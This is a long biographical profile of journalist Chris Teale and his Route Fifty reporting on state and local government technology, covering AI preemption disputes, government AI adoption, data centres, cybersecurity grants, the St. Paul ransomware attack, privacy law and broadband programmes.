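# Chris Teale: career and reporting on state and local government technology

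## His career from local news to managing editor of Route Fifty

Chris Teale is a journalist who covers how US states, counties and cities use and regulate technology. He is the managing editor of Route Fifty, a news site for state and local government leaders. He also still covers the technology beat himself, according to Government Executive, a sister site. Several online biographies give out-of-date titles for him. For example, Utility Dive, a trade site for the power industry, lists him as a reporter at Smart Cities Dive, a job he left in 2021.

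### Route Fifty, its publisher and its beat

Route Fifty began in 2014 as the state and local channel of Government Executive and became a separate site a year later. In 2023 it absorbed GCN (Government Computer News), which had covered public-sector IT for nearly 40 years. Route Fifty describes its readers as the people who lead state, county and municipal government, and argues that they can no longer leave technology to specialists. Social services workers depend on software to rank their cases and work through backlogs, and anyone buying that software needs to understand the budget it comes out of. The site's advisory board in April 2024 reflected this readership, with members including a former governor of Maryland, a former mayor of Albuquerque, the elected auditor of Berkeley and the chief information officer of the National Association of Counties.

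GovExec, also called Government Executive Media Group, publishes Route Fifty, Government Executive and Nextgov/FCW, which covers federal technology. In an announcement about its newsrooms, GovExec (2024) described itself first as a "sales and marketing intelligence company" and then as a news organisation, serving both government leaders and contractors. The company that publishes Teale's reporting for public officials therefore also helps businesses sell to the public sector.

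His beat is broad. Of the 20 most recent stories listed under his name on Route Fifty in October 2026, five were in its artificial intelligence section and five were under digital government, which covers broadband, data privacy and the replacement of old computer systems. Four were about people in public service, three about cybersecurity, two about emerging technology and one about how residents experience government services online. Much of what he covers depends on federal money, because federal grants pay for many of the broadband and cybersecurity projects that states and localities run.

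It also involves preemption, the rule that a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Journalists also use the word for federal attempts to invoke the rule. Congress has not yet passed a national data privacy law, so states have written their own, and a preemptive federal law could override years of that work. In 2026 House Republican leaders introduced two privacy bills that would override state laws, as Teale reported in a story that Nextgov/FCW also ran. The year before, a House budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing "any law or regulation" on AI models for ten years. Senators removed that provision, so states could still enforce their AI laws. Much of Teale's recent reporting covers such disputes from the states' perspective.

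### Local news, then smart cities

Most of the public record of Teale's career comes from staff pages, conference biographies and notices in the journalism trade press. These sources are good evidence for his employers and job titles, but they are less complete on dates and don't include his reasons for changing jobs.

He graduated from the University of East Anglia, in England, in 2013 and moved to the Washington, D.C., area shortly afterwards. Talking Biz News, a site that tracks hires and departures in business journalism, has the fullest list of his early employers. The list includes three sports outlets, Bleacher Report, ONE World Sports and Soccer Wire, but gives no dates for them, so he may have worked there before or during his newspaper jobs.

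Teale's local news jobs were in northern Virginia. At the Alexandria Times he worked as a reporter, copy editor and photographer. At Local News Now, an online publisher, he covered local and state politics, business and crime in Arlington County. Utility Dive describes both jobs as general assignment reporting, which has no fixed subject. Technology does not appear in any description of this period, but local government does, and his later readers run governments like those of Arlington and Alexandria.

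Teale began to specialise in February 2018, when he joined Industry Dive, a company that publishes news sites for particular trades, as a reporter for Smart Cities Dive. The term "smart city" is loosely defined, but it roughly means a city that uses technology to improve its services and daily life, and the site interpreted it broadly. A 2019 speaker biography from Smart Cities Connect, a conference for city officials and technology companies, lists the site's subjects as urban mobility, sustainability, resilience, governance and tech. Teale's own areas included ride-hailing, 5G, autonomous vehicles, and dockless bikes and scooters, which riders could leave on the pavement rather than return to a stand. Private companies had brought most of these products onto public streets, and city governments then had to decide on what terms to allow them.

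His stories from the end of that job show the mixture. Utility Dive, which belongs to the same company, credits him with 87 articles, and the latest 25 run from October 2020 to July 2021. Ten of those 25 are about vehicles, including stories on Ford's $29 billion investment in electric cars and the first public look at a robotaxi from Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary. Most of the others are about climate and energy. Utility Dive's readers work in the power industry, so the list probably has a larger share of energy stories than his work as a whole.

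Three of the 25 come close to what he would write about later:

- "Ballot billions", published on 30 October 2020, looked at efforts to fund and finance climate action in the days before that year's election.
- In June 2021 he reported that New York City had ended an exemption for electric vehicles, which blocked a planned ride-hailing service from the company Revel.
- The most recent story on the list, from 19 July 2021, covered the dismissal of a legal challenge to Berkeley's regulation of gas. Its headline called the outcome a win for cities in the fight over carbon emissions.

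The first is about how public bodies pay for things. The other two are about conflicts between a city's rule and a company or industry, and in Berkeley's case the city's power to make the rule was in dispute. Preemption fights also raise the question of who gets to regulate, but they are between levels of government. By then he had also discussed cybersecurity on *What Makes a Smart City um, Smart?*, a Forcepoint podcast episode from his Smart Cities Dive years, where he talked about hackers working as consultants to cities.

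### A year at Morning Consult

Teale then became a technology reporter at Morning Consult, a polling company that also published news. He probably moved there in the summer of 2021. Talking Biz News's notice of the hire is undated, but the accompanying photograph was filed under August 2021, a few weeks after his last listed story for Industry Dive.

In this job, he moved from covering city streets to covering national opinion about technology companies. On the technology podcast That Tech Pod, he discussed a survey in which 56% of US adults supported government regulation of social media companies, four percentage points more than in an earlier October poll. One example can't represent a year's reporting, but it does connect the job to his later work at Route Fifty, where state laws on social media became one of his subjects.

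Teale had left Morning Consult by 25 July 2022, the date of the notice *Morning Consult tech reporter Teale departs* (Ahmed, 2022). He tweeted that it had been "a great run with excellent colleagues who do good work" and told followers to wait for news of what came next. He did not say why he was leaving.

### GovExec, the merger and the promotion

Teale then moved to GovExec, though exactly when is uncertain. His earliest story there with a firm date is Route Fifty's *Public transit systems remain vulnerable to cyber threats* (2023), published that June. It opens with a former contractor for Washington's transit agency who, while on holiday in Russia, opened his computer and logged onto a sensitive agency directory. Four years earlier, outside testers had found "critical" security flaws on one of the agency's trains. Experts told Teale that public transport in general was exposed in the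 same way. He had already spent three years covering urban mobility, and this story focused on its computer security.

At least one of his GovExec stories predates the transit story. A piece on how staff mistrust hinders data sharing appears below it in Government Executive's list, which runs from newest to oldest. His first GovExec byline therefore dates from between late July 2022 and June 2023. It is unclear whether he started at GCN or Route Fifty. The two titles merged in 2023, and GCN's site also carried his stories, so a story's current web address is weak evidence of which newsroom commissioned it.

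Route Fifty's masthead of 25 April 2024 listed six newsroom staff: an executive editor, a deputy editor, an assistant editor, two senior reporters and one reporter, Teale. Alpha Events, which organised a conference in Washington that week, billed him as a technology reporter covering artificial intelligence, cybersecurity, internet connectivity, social media and modernisation. The description no longer mentioned ride-hailing, scooters or climate. He has still written about transport since then, including air taxis and vehicles that exchange data with each other and with the road, but none of the 20 stories of October 2026 is about climate policy. The closest are about data centres' electricity use and local governments buying their own weather equipment.

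In November 2024 GovExec announced that it had merged the editorial teams of Route Fifty and Nextgov/FCW. Jessie Bur, managing editor of Nextgov/FCW since 2022, became executive editor of both, reporting to the company's editor-in-chief, Frank Konkel. Konkel said the teams merged because readers wanted more coverage of how state and local governments use technology, alongside federal coverage. Roush (2024) reported the same day in a trade press article, *NextGov, Route Fifty tap Bur as executive editor*, that the company had laid off staff in the merger and had not disclosed how many. GovExec's announcement did not mention the layoffs.

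Bur was at least the third executive editor of Route Fifty in under three years. Bill Lucia was promoted to the post in January 2022 (GovExec, 2022), and Elizabeth Daigneau held it by April 2024. The merger also changed the site's subject matter. Route Fifty had covered finance, housing and public management alongside technology, but GovExec said in its November announcement that the site and Nextgov/FCW now shared a single focus, the use of technology by federal, state and local governments. This brought the whole site closer to Teale's own subject, since he already covered technology.

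The merger also seems to have brought his work to more federal readers. Of the 20 stories that Nextgov/FCW listed under his name in May 2026, 19 date from after the merger. The other, from April 2024, is about federal rules for making government websites accessible to people with disabilities. Government Executive had already been running his work regularly since 2023, so the merger expanded an existing practice of sharing stories across the company's sites.

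At some point in these months Teale became managing editor, the editor who usually runs a newsroom day to day. No announcement of the promotion has come to light. The April 2024 masthead listed him as a reporter, and by 10 December 2025 he was describing himself on Bluesky, a social network, as "Managing Editor, Route Fifty". The merger took place during the almost 20 months between those dates, but nothing in the public record shows whether it led to the promotion.

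Bylines don't help narrow down when he became managing editor. Washington Technology, a site for government contractors, and City & State PA, which covers Pennsylvania politics, both list him with that title, but sites like these attach a writer's current title to everything in the archive. Government Executive gives him the same title on his June 2023 transit story, which he wrote at least ten months before he could have held it.

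He kept reporting in the new job. Between 6 October and 3 December 2025, he posted links to 23 Route Fifty stories on Bluesky. Five came from the annual conference of the National Association of State Chief Information Officers in Denver, and two from a gathering of government technology leaders in Minneapolis. Route Fifty's list of his work from that December includes stories on drones, broadband permits and an AI system for sorting rubbish in southeastern Virginia.

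## His reporting on artificial intelligence in state and local government

Teale wrote about artificial intelligence occasionally in early 2024 and regularly by the end of 2025. Saved copies of his author pages, which each list his 20 most recent stories, give a rough measure of the change. In April 2024, three of the 20 stories on his GCN page were about AI, with two filed under emerging technology and one under workforce. His Route Fifty page listed five stories filed in an AI section in December 2025 and five again in October 2026. Three others on the October page mentioned AI in the headline or summary, but their subjects were privacy law, cyberattack drills and a historian's speech.

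Twenty stories is a small sample, and the site's sections changed along with the reporting. Route Fifty files data centre stories under AI, including one from 2025 about whether utilities could supply enough power. In 2024 that story might have gone in another section. The shift in subject matter is clearer. The three stories from 2024 were about how governments should use AI, how to train their staff and how to write laws against election deepfakes. Two of the five from December 2025 were about federal attempts to override state AI laws, and three of the five from October 2026 were about data centres.

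### The ten-year moratorium

Teale had been following the attempts to override state laws since May 2025. In Route Fifty's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025), he reported that the House Energy and Commerce Committee had written a moratorium on state AI regulation into its part of President Trump's budget bill. His opening line described a bar on enforcing new laws, but the text he quoted would have suspended existing laws too. The moratorium would have covered AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, and it would have applied to every "political subdivision" of a state, which means counties and cities.

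Four of the five people he quoted were against it. Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat on the committee, said AI companies would be able to ignore privacy protections and let deepfakes spread. Alex Whitaker of the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) said states had written their own AI standards because they could not wait for Congress. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned of a "lawless and unaccountable zone". Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, pointed to social media, saying Congress had stalled on it for a decade and the country was still dealing with the results.

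The supporter was Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank. Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending in statehouses and argued that 50 different sets of rules would crush American companies competing with China. He and Carson agreed that the country had no national AI law, but Thierer wanted states to stop regulating AI while Congress wrote one, whereas Carson wanted Congress to write it first.

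Teale also reported that the moratorium might have violated the Senate's Byrd Rule, which limits extraneous provisions in budget bills of this kind.

The following month the Senate Commerce Committee replaced the ban with a financial penalty, as Teale explained in Route Fifty's *Senate reconciliation bill text tweaks state AI regulation ban* (2025). States that wanted to regulate AI during the ten years would lose federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Opponents, who by then came from both parties, still objected. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had voted for the House bill but now said she regretted it. She argued that nobody could know what AI would be able to do in five or ten years and that states needed to keep the power to respond. More than 200 state legislators signed a letter against any moratorium.

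Observers had called for Congress to set minimum rules and let states and cities add to them. Asha Palmer of Skillsoft, a software training company, said the additions mattered because a harm in California might not be a harm in Texas. Teale's story quotes no supporter of the moratorium and does not explain why the committee wanted one.

Teale's July story for Route Fifty, *AI moratorium could return despite removal from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* (2025), gave the moratorium's supporters much more space. Senators had voted 99-1 to remove the provision, and the leaders of the National Conference of State Legislatures were celebrating. But the ALFA Institute, a technology accelerator backed by former House Speaker Kevin McCarthy, wrote that the idea would "live to fight another day". The story attributed the prediction of a second attempt to experts, but the one it named, the ALFA Institute, wanted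 that attempt to succeed.

The two sides also disagreed about how state laws affect the rest of the country. Seventeen Republican governors had asked their party's leaders in Congress to drop the provision and let states act as "laboratories of democracy". Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative, said a moratorium would freeze his state's regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test new AI products while the state studies the effects. Thierer replied, in effect, that such experiments affect other states too. If California and New York write the strictest rules, companies everywhere have to follow them, and those two states end up setting national policy. Thierer's objection fits rules for products sold nationwide better than it fits a voluntary test programme like Utah's.

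### The return of preemption and Trump's order

The idea of federal preemption of state AI laws came back within months. In Route Fifty's *Threat of AI law preemption has states on edge again* (2025), Teale reported that House Republicans were considering adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. He also reported on a leaked draft executive order that would withhold federal funds from states whose AI rules the administration thought too onerous. Those funds included grants from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), the federal fund of about $42 billion for internet connections.

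Almost 300 state lawmakers wrote to Congress in protest. Doug Robinson, NASCIO's executive director, responded to the claim that preemption would help protect children online by saying that it would take away the states' ability to do so. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist at Harvard, told Teale that blocking the states while Congress did nothing would be "kind of disastrous". One of his reasons was that if states try different rules, everyone can see which ones work. Teale also reported the opposing view of Brendan Carr, chair of the Federal Communications Commission, that the agency had a role in blocking "heavy handed" state regulation.

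Trump signed an order that December. According to Teale's account in Route Fifty's *Trump AI preemption order likely to face legal challenges* (2025), it worked in three steps:

- The Commerce Department and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, would identify state laws that interfered with federal policy.
- A task force led by the Justice Department would challenge those laws.
- Commerce would tell the states concerned that they could no longer receive BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the part of the money for purposes other than building networks.

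More than 160 legislators from 28 states had already written to defend those funds, which they wanted for things like faster permitting, workforce training, cybersecurity and telehealth.

Carson predicted that the order would "hit a brick wall in the courts", because it relied on too broad a reading of Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce. Maya Wiley, who leads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, also expected it to fail in court and called its exemptions hollow. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, accused Trump and Sacks of "running a con". Two people from industry welcomed the order. Craig Albright of the Business Software Alliance said a national approach would encourage businesses to adopt AI, and Tim Miller of the AI company Dataminr said a patchwork of state rules made it hard to innovate for governments.

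In November, responding to reports of the order, California state senator Thomas Umberg called preemption a "dereliction of duty" that would shut down state protections for children. Route Fifty used the phrase in the summary of Teale's story, but the version that Trump later signed exempted child safety laws, as Teale reported further down in the same story.

In each of the five stories, opponents of preemption outnumber supporters. State officials are Route Fifty's readers and were mostly opposed, which probably explains much of the imbalance.

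### How the predictions turned out

The idea of preempting state AI laws returned, as the ALFA Institute had predicted. Republicans tried and failed to add preemption to the defence bill in December 2025, according to LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*, and Trump issued his order later that month. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) described a narrower measure than the original moratorium, one that would last three years instead of ten and cover state laws on AI development.

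Opponents still thought it was too broad. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) quoted a letter in which more than 200 lawmakers from 42 states said "development" could cover laws on training models with copyrighted work, discrimination against workers and homebuyers, and consumer privacy. The lawmakers also made the comparison with social media that Carson had made to Teale a year earlier.

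Teale had also reported in his July 2025 story that a repeat effort could succeed. The dispute was still open in early December 2026. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, covered a panel where a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate took competing positions. Teale had quoted the lawmaker, Fiefia, on the same question 17 months earlier.

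Carson's prediction about the courts is harder to judge. In March 2026 the law firm Ropes & Gray called the administration's success "far from certain" in *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State AI Regulation* (2026), and expected its legal theories to meet significant obstacles. That supports Carson's doubts about the order but not his confidence that it would lose. Nearly a year after the signing, the Electronic Privacy Information Center was still arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

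Thierer correctly predicted that California and New York would take the lead, and by March 2026 both had safety laws for the most advanced AI models. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) predicted that the administration would go after those laws first, although Trump's order named only Colorado's. But Republican states were legislating too, which doesn't fit Thierer's picture of a fight driven by California and New York. Fifty Republican state lawmakers had signed a letter on the issue, and one of them, Thad Claggett of Ohio, told Axios that he would keep working on his own AI bill.

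### AI inside government

Teale has also covered how governments use AI. In an April 2024 story, experts argued that AI is a tool and not an innovation in itself. They said some state and local governments might adopt it everywhere and others more slowly, and they saw no point in racing to be first. Another story from the same weeks recommended a shared list of AI definitions and basic training for every employee.

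In *Business group calls for better coordination as California adopts AI* (Route Fifty, 2026), Teale reported on a study by the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association. California's agencies were ahead of most others in adopting AI. The state was using it in its health insurance marketplace, judges were testing an AI clerk, and cities were using AI to speed up building permits. Los Angeles County used it to search and summarise complicated documents in public benefits programmes. In Long Beach, though, a trial chatbot reportedly gave residents outdated or wrong information.

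The group thought agencies were buying these tools without being able to judge them. Vendors gave incomplete or inconsistent answers about a model's performance, its training data and what would happen to residents' personal information. Jake Brymner, who wrote the study, said that buying AI was a policy decision as well as a technical one, because it can change services, jobs and who is responsible for mistakes. Besides checking whether a tool works, an agency should therefore consider the problem it wants to solve, the data involved and how the tool would change dealings between residents and staff.

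The study's main proposals were practical:

- Each local agency should name someone to lead on AI policy, check which AI tools it already uses and publish a list of them.
- The state should pay for training and tell agencies what information to demand from vendors.
- It should also provide a place to test tools on synthetic data, which is artificial data that stands in for real residents' records.

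All three people Teale quoted were from the group or its policy institute, so the story has no reply from Long Beach or any company that sells to cities. But the group favours wider use of AI, which makes its criticism of how governments buy it more persuasive.

Virginia took a different approach when it used AI to review its regulations. According to Nextgov/FCW's summary of Teale's story, in the second half of 2025 the state gave the lead role to Vulcan Technologies, a start-up founded by three Ivy League graduates who hoped to expand to other states and the federal government. The job was unusually sensitive for a young company because regulations bind everyone in the state. Brymner's questions about evaluating vendors would apply there too, although his study was about California.

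Some states have appointed chief AI officers to oversee this sort of work. Teale reported in December 2025 that the first people in the job were still working out what it involved, while their states were still unsure how the technology would develop. He has also covered uses that need less oversight, such as the waste-sorting system in southeastern Virginia. Officials there expected it to double the recycling rate and extend the life of the region's landfills.

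### Deepfakes and governors' orders

States also regulate how other people use AI, and election deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) were an early case. In spring 2024, Teale covered a report from NewDEAL, a progressive group, on how states could write laws against them. The group worried about deepfakes that discourage people from voting. It recommended laws that target a particular harm and can adapt as the technology changes.

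In 2026 a federal judge found that one election deepfake law probably violates the First Amendment but did not strike it down, according to Route Fifty. A law against false political content restricts political speech, which American courts protect strongly. How states draft AI laws therefore matters even if Congress does not preempt them, because such laws can still be challenged under the First Amendment.

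Governors can issue executive orders without waiting for a legislature, and by October 2026 Teale had reported on two. Newsom's order in California was meant to increase oversight of AI, and came ten months after he had attacked Trump's attempt to limit what states could do. In Virginia, Governor Abigail Spanberger's order tightened the standards for data centres. Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres, so the buildings and their demand for electricity are the most visible effect of AI for many residents.

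### Data centres

Teale's stories on data centres start with electricity supply. In late 2025 he covered a survey by the engineering company Black & Veatch, in which more than half of utility leaders said the availability of power was the biggest obstacle to getting data centres running. By October 2026 the debate had shifted to who should pay. The House had passed a bill that would require state regulators to have a strategy for making large consumers pay for their own power, whereas the moratorium would have stopped states from acting on AI.

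Teale reported on a poll from the research company Public First and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, in which 46% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities and 26% supported them. Data centres were by far the least popular kind of development in the survey.

Some cities still want data centres. *How one city balances its economy and community needs on data centers* (2026) describes Colorado Springs, which hoped to attract them while being open about the process and protecting residents' quality of life. An economic development leader there told Teale that being proactive was crucial. That seems sensible given how much opposition the poll found, because a city that sets its terms early can settle questions about power and noise before residents are arguing over a particular site. St. Louis also hoped its economy would benefit from a new AI centre,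 which would offer computing power and try to make the region a hub for the technology.

Public opinion was also the background to Teale's *Does state-and-local AI need a rebrand?* (13 November 2026). Earlier that month, voters had rejected data centres in local ballot initiatives. President Trump had proposed calling AI "super intelligence", but speakers at a conference told AI's supporters to worry less about branding and to emphasise the efficiencies it can bring. The advice is close to what experts had told Teale in April 2024, when they called AI a tool. It will be easier to follow in Los Angeles County than in Long Beach, because Los Angeles County staff can point to documents they no longer have to search by hand.

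## His reporting on cybersecurity, data privacy and digital services

Apart from AI, Teale writes mainly about cybersecurity, data privacy and online public services. He often reports federal decisions alongside state officials' reactions.

### The cybersecurity grants

Congress created the $1 billion State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program in 2021 to help states and localities pay for cyber defence. Teale explained how it worked in Route Fifty's *As cyber grant program hits the halfway mark, feds laud states' progress* (2024). Each state had to set up a planning committee and write a long-term plan, but did not have to spend set amounts on particular kinds of project. All but one state had submitted a plan.

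The federal government paid 90% of the cost at first, and its share was due to fall by ten percentage points a year. Federal officials wanted states to keep the projects going after the grants ended, though they admitted that the rising bill could be a "huge lift" for state budgets. Bess Mitchell, chief of grant operations at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), told a conference panel that she did not foresee "a blanket extension". She thought states could best argue for more money by showing the impact of their projects.

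Teale reported the following year that the programme had helped fund 839 projects by August 2024, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The projects included writing security policies, hiring contractors and replacing equipment. The figure does not measure how many attacks they prevented. States had received only $172 million of the $1 billion by that August.

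The programme expired in September 2025. Teale reported in Route Fifty's *Government funding deal reups cyber grant program* (2025) that Congress revived it temporarily two months later, in the deal that ended a 43-day government shutdown, but did not specify the amount of new funding. Within days the House passed a longer renewal, the PILLAR Act, by voice vote. According to Route Fifty's *House votes to reup cyber grant program* (2025), the bill would fix the federal share at 60% for a single applicant and 70% for a group. Under the original schedule, the share would have fallen to 60% in the fourth year, so the bill would mainly have stopped it from falling further.

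Both of Teale's November stories describe the PILLAR Act as a ten-year renewal. The National Association of Counties' *Congress Considers Bills to Reauthorize State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program* gives the end date as 2033, about eight years away. Teale also covered a Senate bill from Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and John Cornyn, a Republican. The text of that bill (U.S. Senate, 2025) authorises grants for only the 2026 fiscal year.

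Mitchell's doubts proved well founded. The PILLAR Act stalled in the Senate, and Congress had not renewed the programme by 1 September 2026, according to Quinlan's *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities* (2026) for the rival site StateScoop. Technology leaders from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still asking for renewal in November, StateTech reported in *States to Congress* (2026).

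Supporters have also asked for very different amounts. Teale twice reported a request from technology trade groups for $4.5 billion over two years. Quinlan reported that a coalition of state and local associations asked the Senate in June 2026 for $300 million for one year. Some of the trade groups' members sell security products, so their figure is weaker evidence of what governments need.

### The attack on St. Paul

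The city of St. Paul, Minnesota, detected a cyberattack on 25 July 2025. Staff first thought it was one of the attacks that governments repel every day. They disabled compromised accounts and isolated servers, then shut down the whole network after finding that the hackers were encrypting data. FOX 9's *St. Paul data breach* dates the full shutdown to 28 July.

Emergency services kept running, but police sometimes used radios instead of laptops, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *St. Paul finds low-tech workarounds to keep city running through cyberattack response*. Residents could not pay water bills online or use library Wi-Fi. Before restoring its systems, the city had to check the devices and reset the passwords of 3,500 employees, according to CBS News' *St. Paul officials say city systems will start coming online*.

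Teale covered the recovery that autumn in Route Fifty's *St. Paul officials still dealing with summer cyberattack's fallout* (2025). By 22 October the city had restored 75% of its systems. Minnesota's governor had sent the National Guard's cyber team, which stayed for 17 days. Jaime Wascalus, the city's chief information officer, told a conference session that her staff were "amazing, but we don't have enough of them". Lt. Col. Brian Morgan of the Guard said he already had phone numbers for everyone from the FBI to state investigators.

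Minnesota had prepared for this with a whole-of-state cybersecurity plan, under which the state and its local governments share defences and threat information. In 2024, Teale had reported on a similar arrangement in Louisiana, where local governments that knew the Guard from its hurricane response were getting used to seeing it after cyberattacks. Rick Schute, St. Paul's emergency management director, said "We will fall to our level of preparedness," arguing that training matters more than hoping people will cope in an emergency.

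After the attack, the city could not recover old applications that departments had put off replacing for years, and it had to launch a new permitting and licensing system early, in September.

Everyone Teale quoted had worked on the response, and officials would not comment on how the hackers got in. His story is therefore good evidence of how the agencies worked together, but not of whether better defences would have kept the hackers out. The ransomware group Interlock claimed to have posted 43 gigabytes of parks department data. The city refused to pay a ransom and later notified 12,484 residents and employees about the breach, FOX 9 reported.

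### AI-enabled attacks and practice ranges

In 2026 Teale reported on fears that AI would make such attacks more common. His Route Fifty article *'No time to waste' in prepping governments for AI cyber threats* covered a letter from Chuck Schumer, the Senate's top Democrat, to the Department of Homeland Security. Anthropic had recently said its Claude Mythos Preview model was "strikingly capable" at finding security flaws. Schumer warned that AI could hack critical infrastructure within a year and asked for a federal plan by 1 July. In the letter, which Senate Democrats published, he also said the same models could help governments find and fix their own flaws.

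Schumer also complained that the federal government had stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which had given free security help to about 18,000 public bodies and infrastructure operators. The centre now relied on paying members. For the administration's side, Teale used earlier remarks by Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who said agencies were looking for ways to share more information with states. Cairncross did not address the lost funding in those remarks.

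One way to prepare is to use cyber ranges, closed virtual environments where staff practise attacks and defence on a simulation of their own network. Route Fifty's *How cyber ranges can help build trust in AI* (2026) opens with a four-day exercise in Ohio that brought together the National Guard, state agencies and private companies. Dan Waddell of IBM suggested starting executives and technical staff in separate AI exercises, then combining the two groups. He thought people would come to trust AI by using it somewhere safe.

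Other speakers thought AI could improve the ranges themselves. Simon Vernon of the SANS Institute, a training company, said ranges can feel "static". Panellists thought AI agents that teach and correct participants were still a long way off, which seems cautious compared with Schumer's one-year warning about AI hacking. Zach Tudor of Idaho National Laboratory raised the harder problem of how to measure a security team's progress when the threats keep changing.

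### Privacy law and children's social media

By June 2026, 22 states had their own data privacy laws. In *Congress tries again on national preemptive data privacy law* (Route Fifty, 2026), Teale described the two House Republican bills that would override them, focusing on the SECURE Data Act. That bill would let people see and delete their data and opt out of its sale. Companies would need consent to process sensitive data, and a parent's consent for data about children and teenagers. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce the rules.

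The sponsors wanted to end a "confusing and ineffective privacy patchwork", and some experts had warned that complying with so many laws was a nightmare for companies. *New federal privacy bill called a 'consensus' of existing state laws* (2026), a Route Fifty story that may not be by Teale, reported another argument from a House hearing. Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance said earlier federal bills had started from a blank slate, while this one could build on rights that legislatures in both Republican and Democratic states had already accepted. People in states without a privacy law would gain those rights too.

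Opponents said the bill took too little from the state laws it would replace. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Teale that it would "entirely destroy" years of state work. At the hearing, Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center called it weaker than the weakest state law. It would not require companies to honour universal opt-outs, which let people refuse data sales quickly, or to assess the risks of how they use data. It also would not let individuals sue. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that states would be "forever barred" from responding to new harms.

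Both sides agreed that the bill resembled some state laws. They disagreed mainly about whether a federal law should be a minimum or a maximum. A minimum would give people the same new rights and let states add more, but companies would still face different rules in different places. Alex Whitaker of NASCIO told Teale that stopping states from keeping their own standards was "always a problem for us".

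By late September, a federal privacy law looked "highly unlikely" that year (Quinlan, 2026, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*). Around the same time, a Virginia delegate argued in one of Teale's stories that states would keep regulating because residents were scared of technology and wanted help.

States have also passed laws on children's use of social media while Congress has not acted. In 2024 Teale covered Florida's ban on accounts for children under 14, which opponents said violated the First Amendment. That spring he also reported that Americans were sceptical of online age checks. A site usually has to collect personal data to verify someone's age, so a law meant to protect children can create a privacy risk for every user. Supporters of a national privacy law can argue that it would make age checks easier to accept. Teale was still reporting the same obstacles in late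 2025.

### Broadband, accessible websites and online services

Teale has reported repeatedly on BEAD, the federal broadband fund. He reported early on that the Trump administration might change the programme or take money back. In late 2025, federal officials approved the first 18 final plans from states and territories and said the revised plans saved $6 billion. By October 2026, about $21 billion of the fund remained, and Teale reported that states could use at least some of it to connect places the programme had missed.

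Teale has covered programs to help people afford and use the internet. In 2024 he reported on the last weeks of the Affordable Connectivity Program, a federal subsidy for household internet bills. The subsidy was about to fall from $30 to $14 a month for some households, and would then run out unless Congress acted. The Trump administration later cancelled the digital equity grants, which were meant to help people get online and learn digital skills. According to Government Executive's list of his stories, a nonprofit that had expected some of the money sued to restore it. In May 2026, a year after the cancellation, advocates and lawmakers were still campaigning to get the grants back.

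In April 2024, Teale reported on the first federal rule explaining how the Americans with Disabilities Act, then more than 30 years old, applies to government websites. The rule would make public services easier for people with disabilities to use, but it would cost states and localities a lot of money. As the deadline for larger governments approached in 2026, he reported that it was still unclear how federal officials would enforce the rule, according to Nextgov/FCW's summary. Smaller governments had another year to comply.

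Some of his stories are about a single local service. Columbus, Ohio, replaced paper income tax filing with a single online portal. In the small city of Roosevelt, Utah, new systems cut payroll from a three-day job to three hours. More than 20 states accept mobile driver's licences, but Teale reported that relatively few residents have one. Local leaders on a webinar he covered said that communicating with residents was harder than the technology.

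### What his bylines can show

The 20 stories on Teale's December 2025 byline list begin shortly before the House vote of 17 November, so he was publishing about three a week or more. In the full stories, he relies heavily on state and local officials, their national associations, policy groups and technology companies for information.

Many of Teale's stories start with an event or a publication. In a sample of the 40 stories on his Route Fifty lists from December 2025 and October 2026, at least eight came from conferences, speeches or webinars, and at least four from reports or polls. Two of the eight came from events run by his own employer, the GovExec Cloud Summit and Route Fifty's Innovation Spotlight. These counts may be low because the one-sentence summaries often leave out where a story began. The summaries for the St. Paul and cyber range stories, for example, don't mention the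 conferences where he heard the speakers.

Conferences give a reporter access to many officials at once, but the organisers choose the speakers, who tend to be people with a success to describe or something to sell. This may help explain why Teale's St. Paul story covers cooperation between agencies at length but includes no residents.

Bylines are much weaker evidence of his opinions. They don't show who chose a story or wrote its headline, and in many newsrooms editors do both. As managing editor, he probably has more say over these decisions than he did as a reporter. Even a judgement in the text may not be his. The March 2024 story calls the cybersecurity grants a "much-needed" investment without attributing the view to anyone, but an editor could have added the phrase.

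## What he has said in his own voice

Teale's opinions are easiest to find in a 2021 podcast interview, where he talked at length about cities, cars and hackers. His later public statements are shorter, and in most of them he was presenting a poll, speaking for his publication or asking other people questions.

### What makes a city smart

Forcepoint, a cybersecurity company, released the interview on 17 August 2021 as a 47-minute episode of its podcast *To the Point*. The hosts, Rachael and Eric, introduced Teale as a reporter at Smart Cities Dive, a job he was leaving at about that time. Forcepoint reran the episode on 1 August 2023 as *Back from the Archives! What Makes a City Smart?* and still gave his old job title, although he was at GovExec by then.

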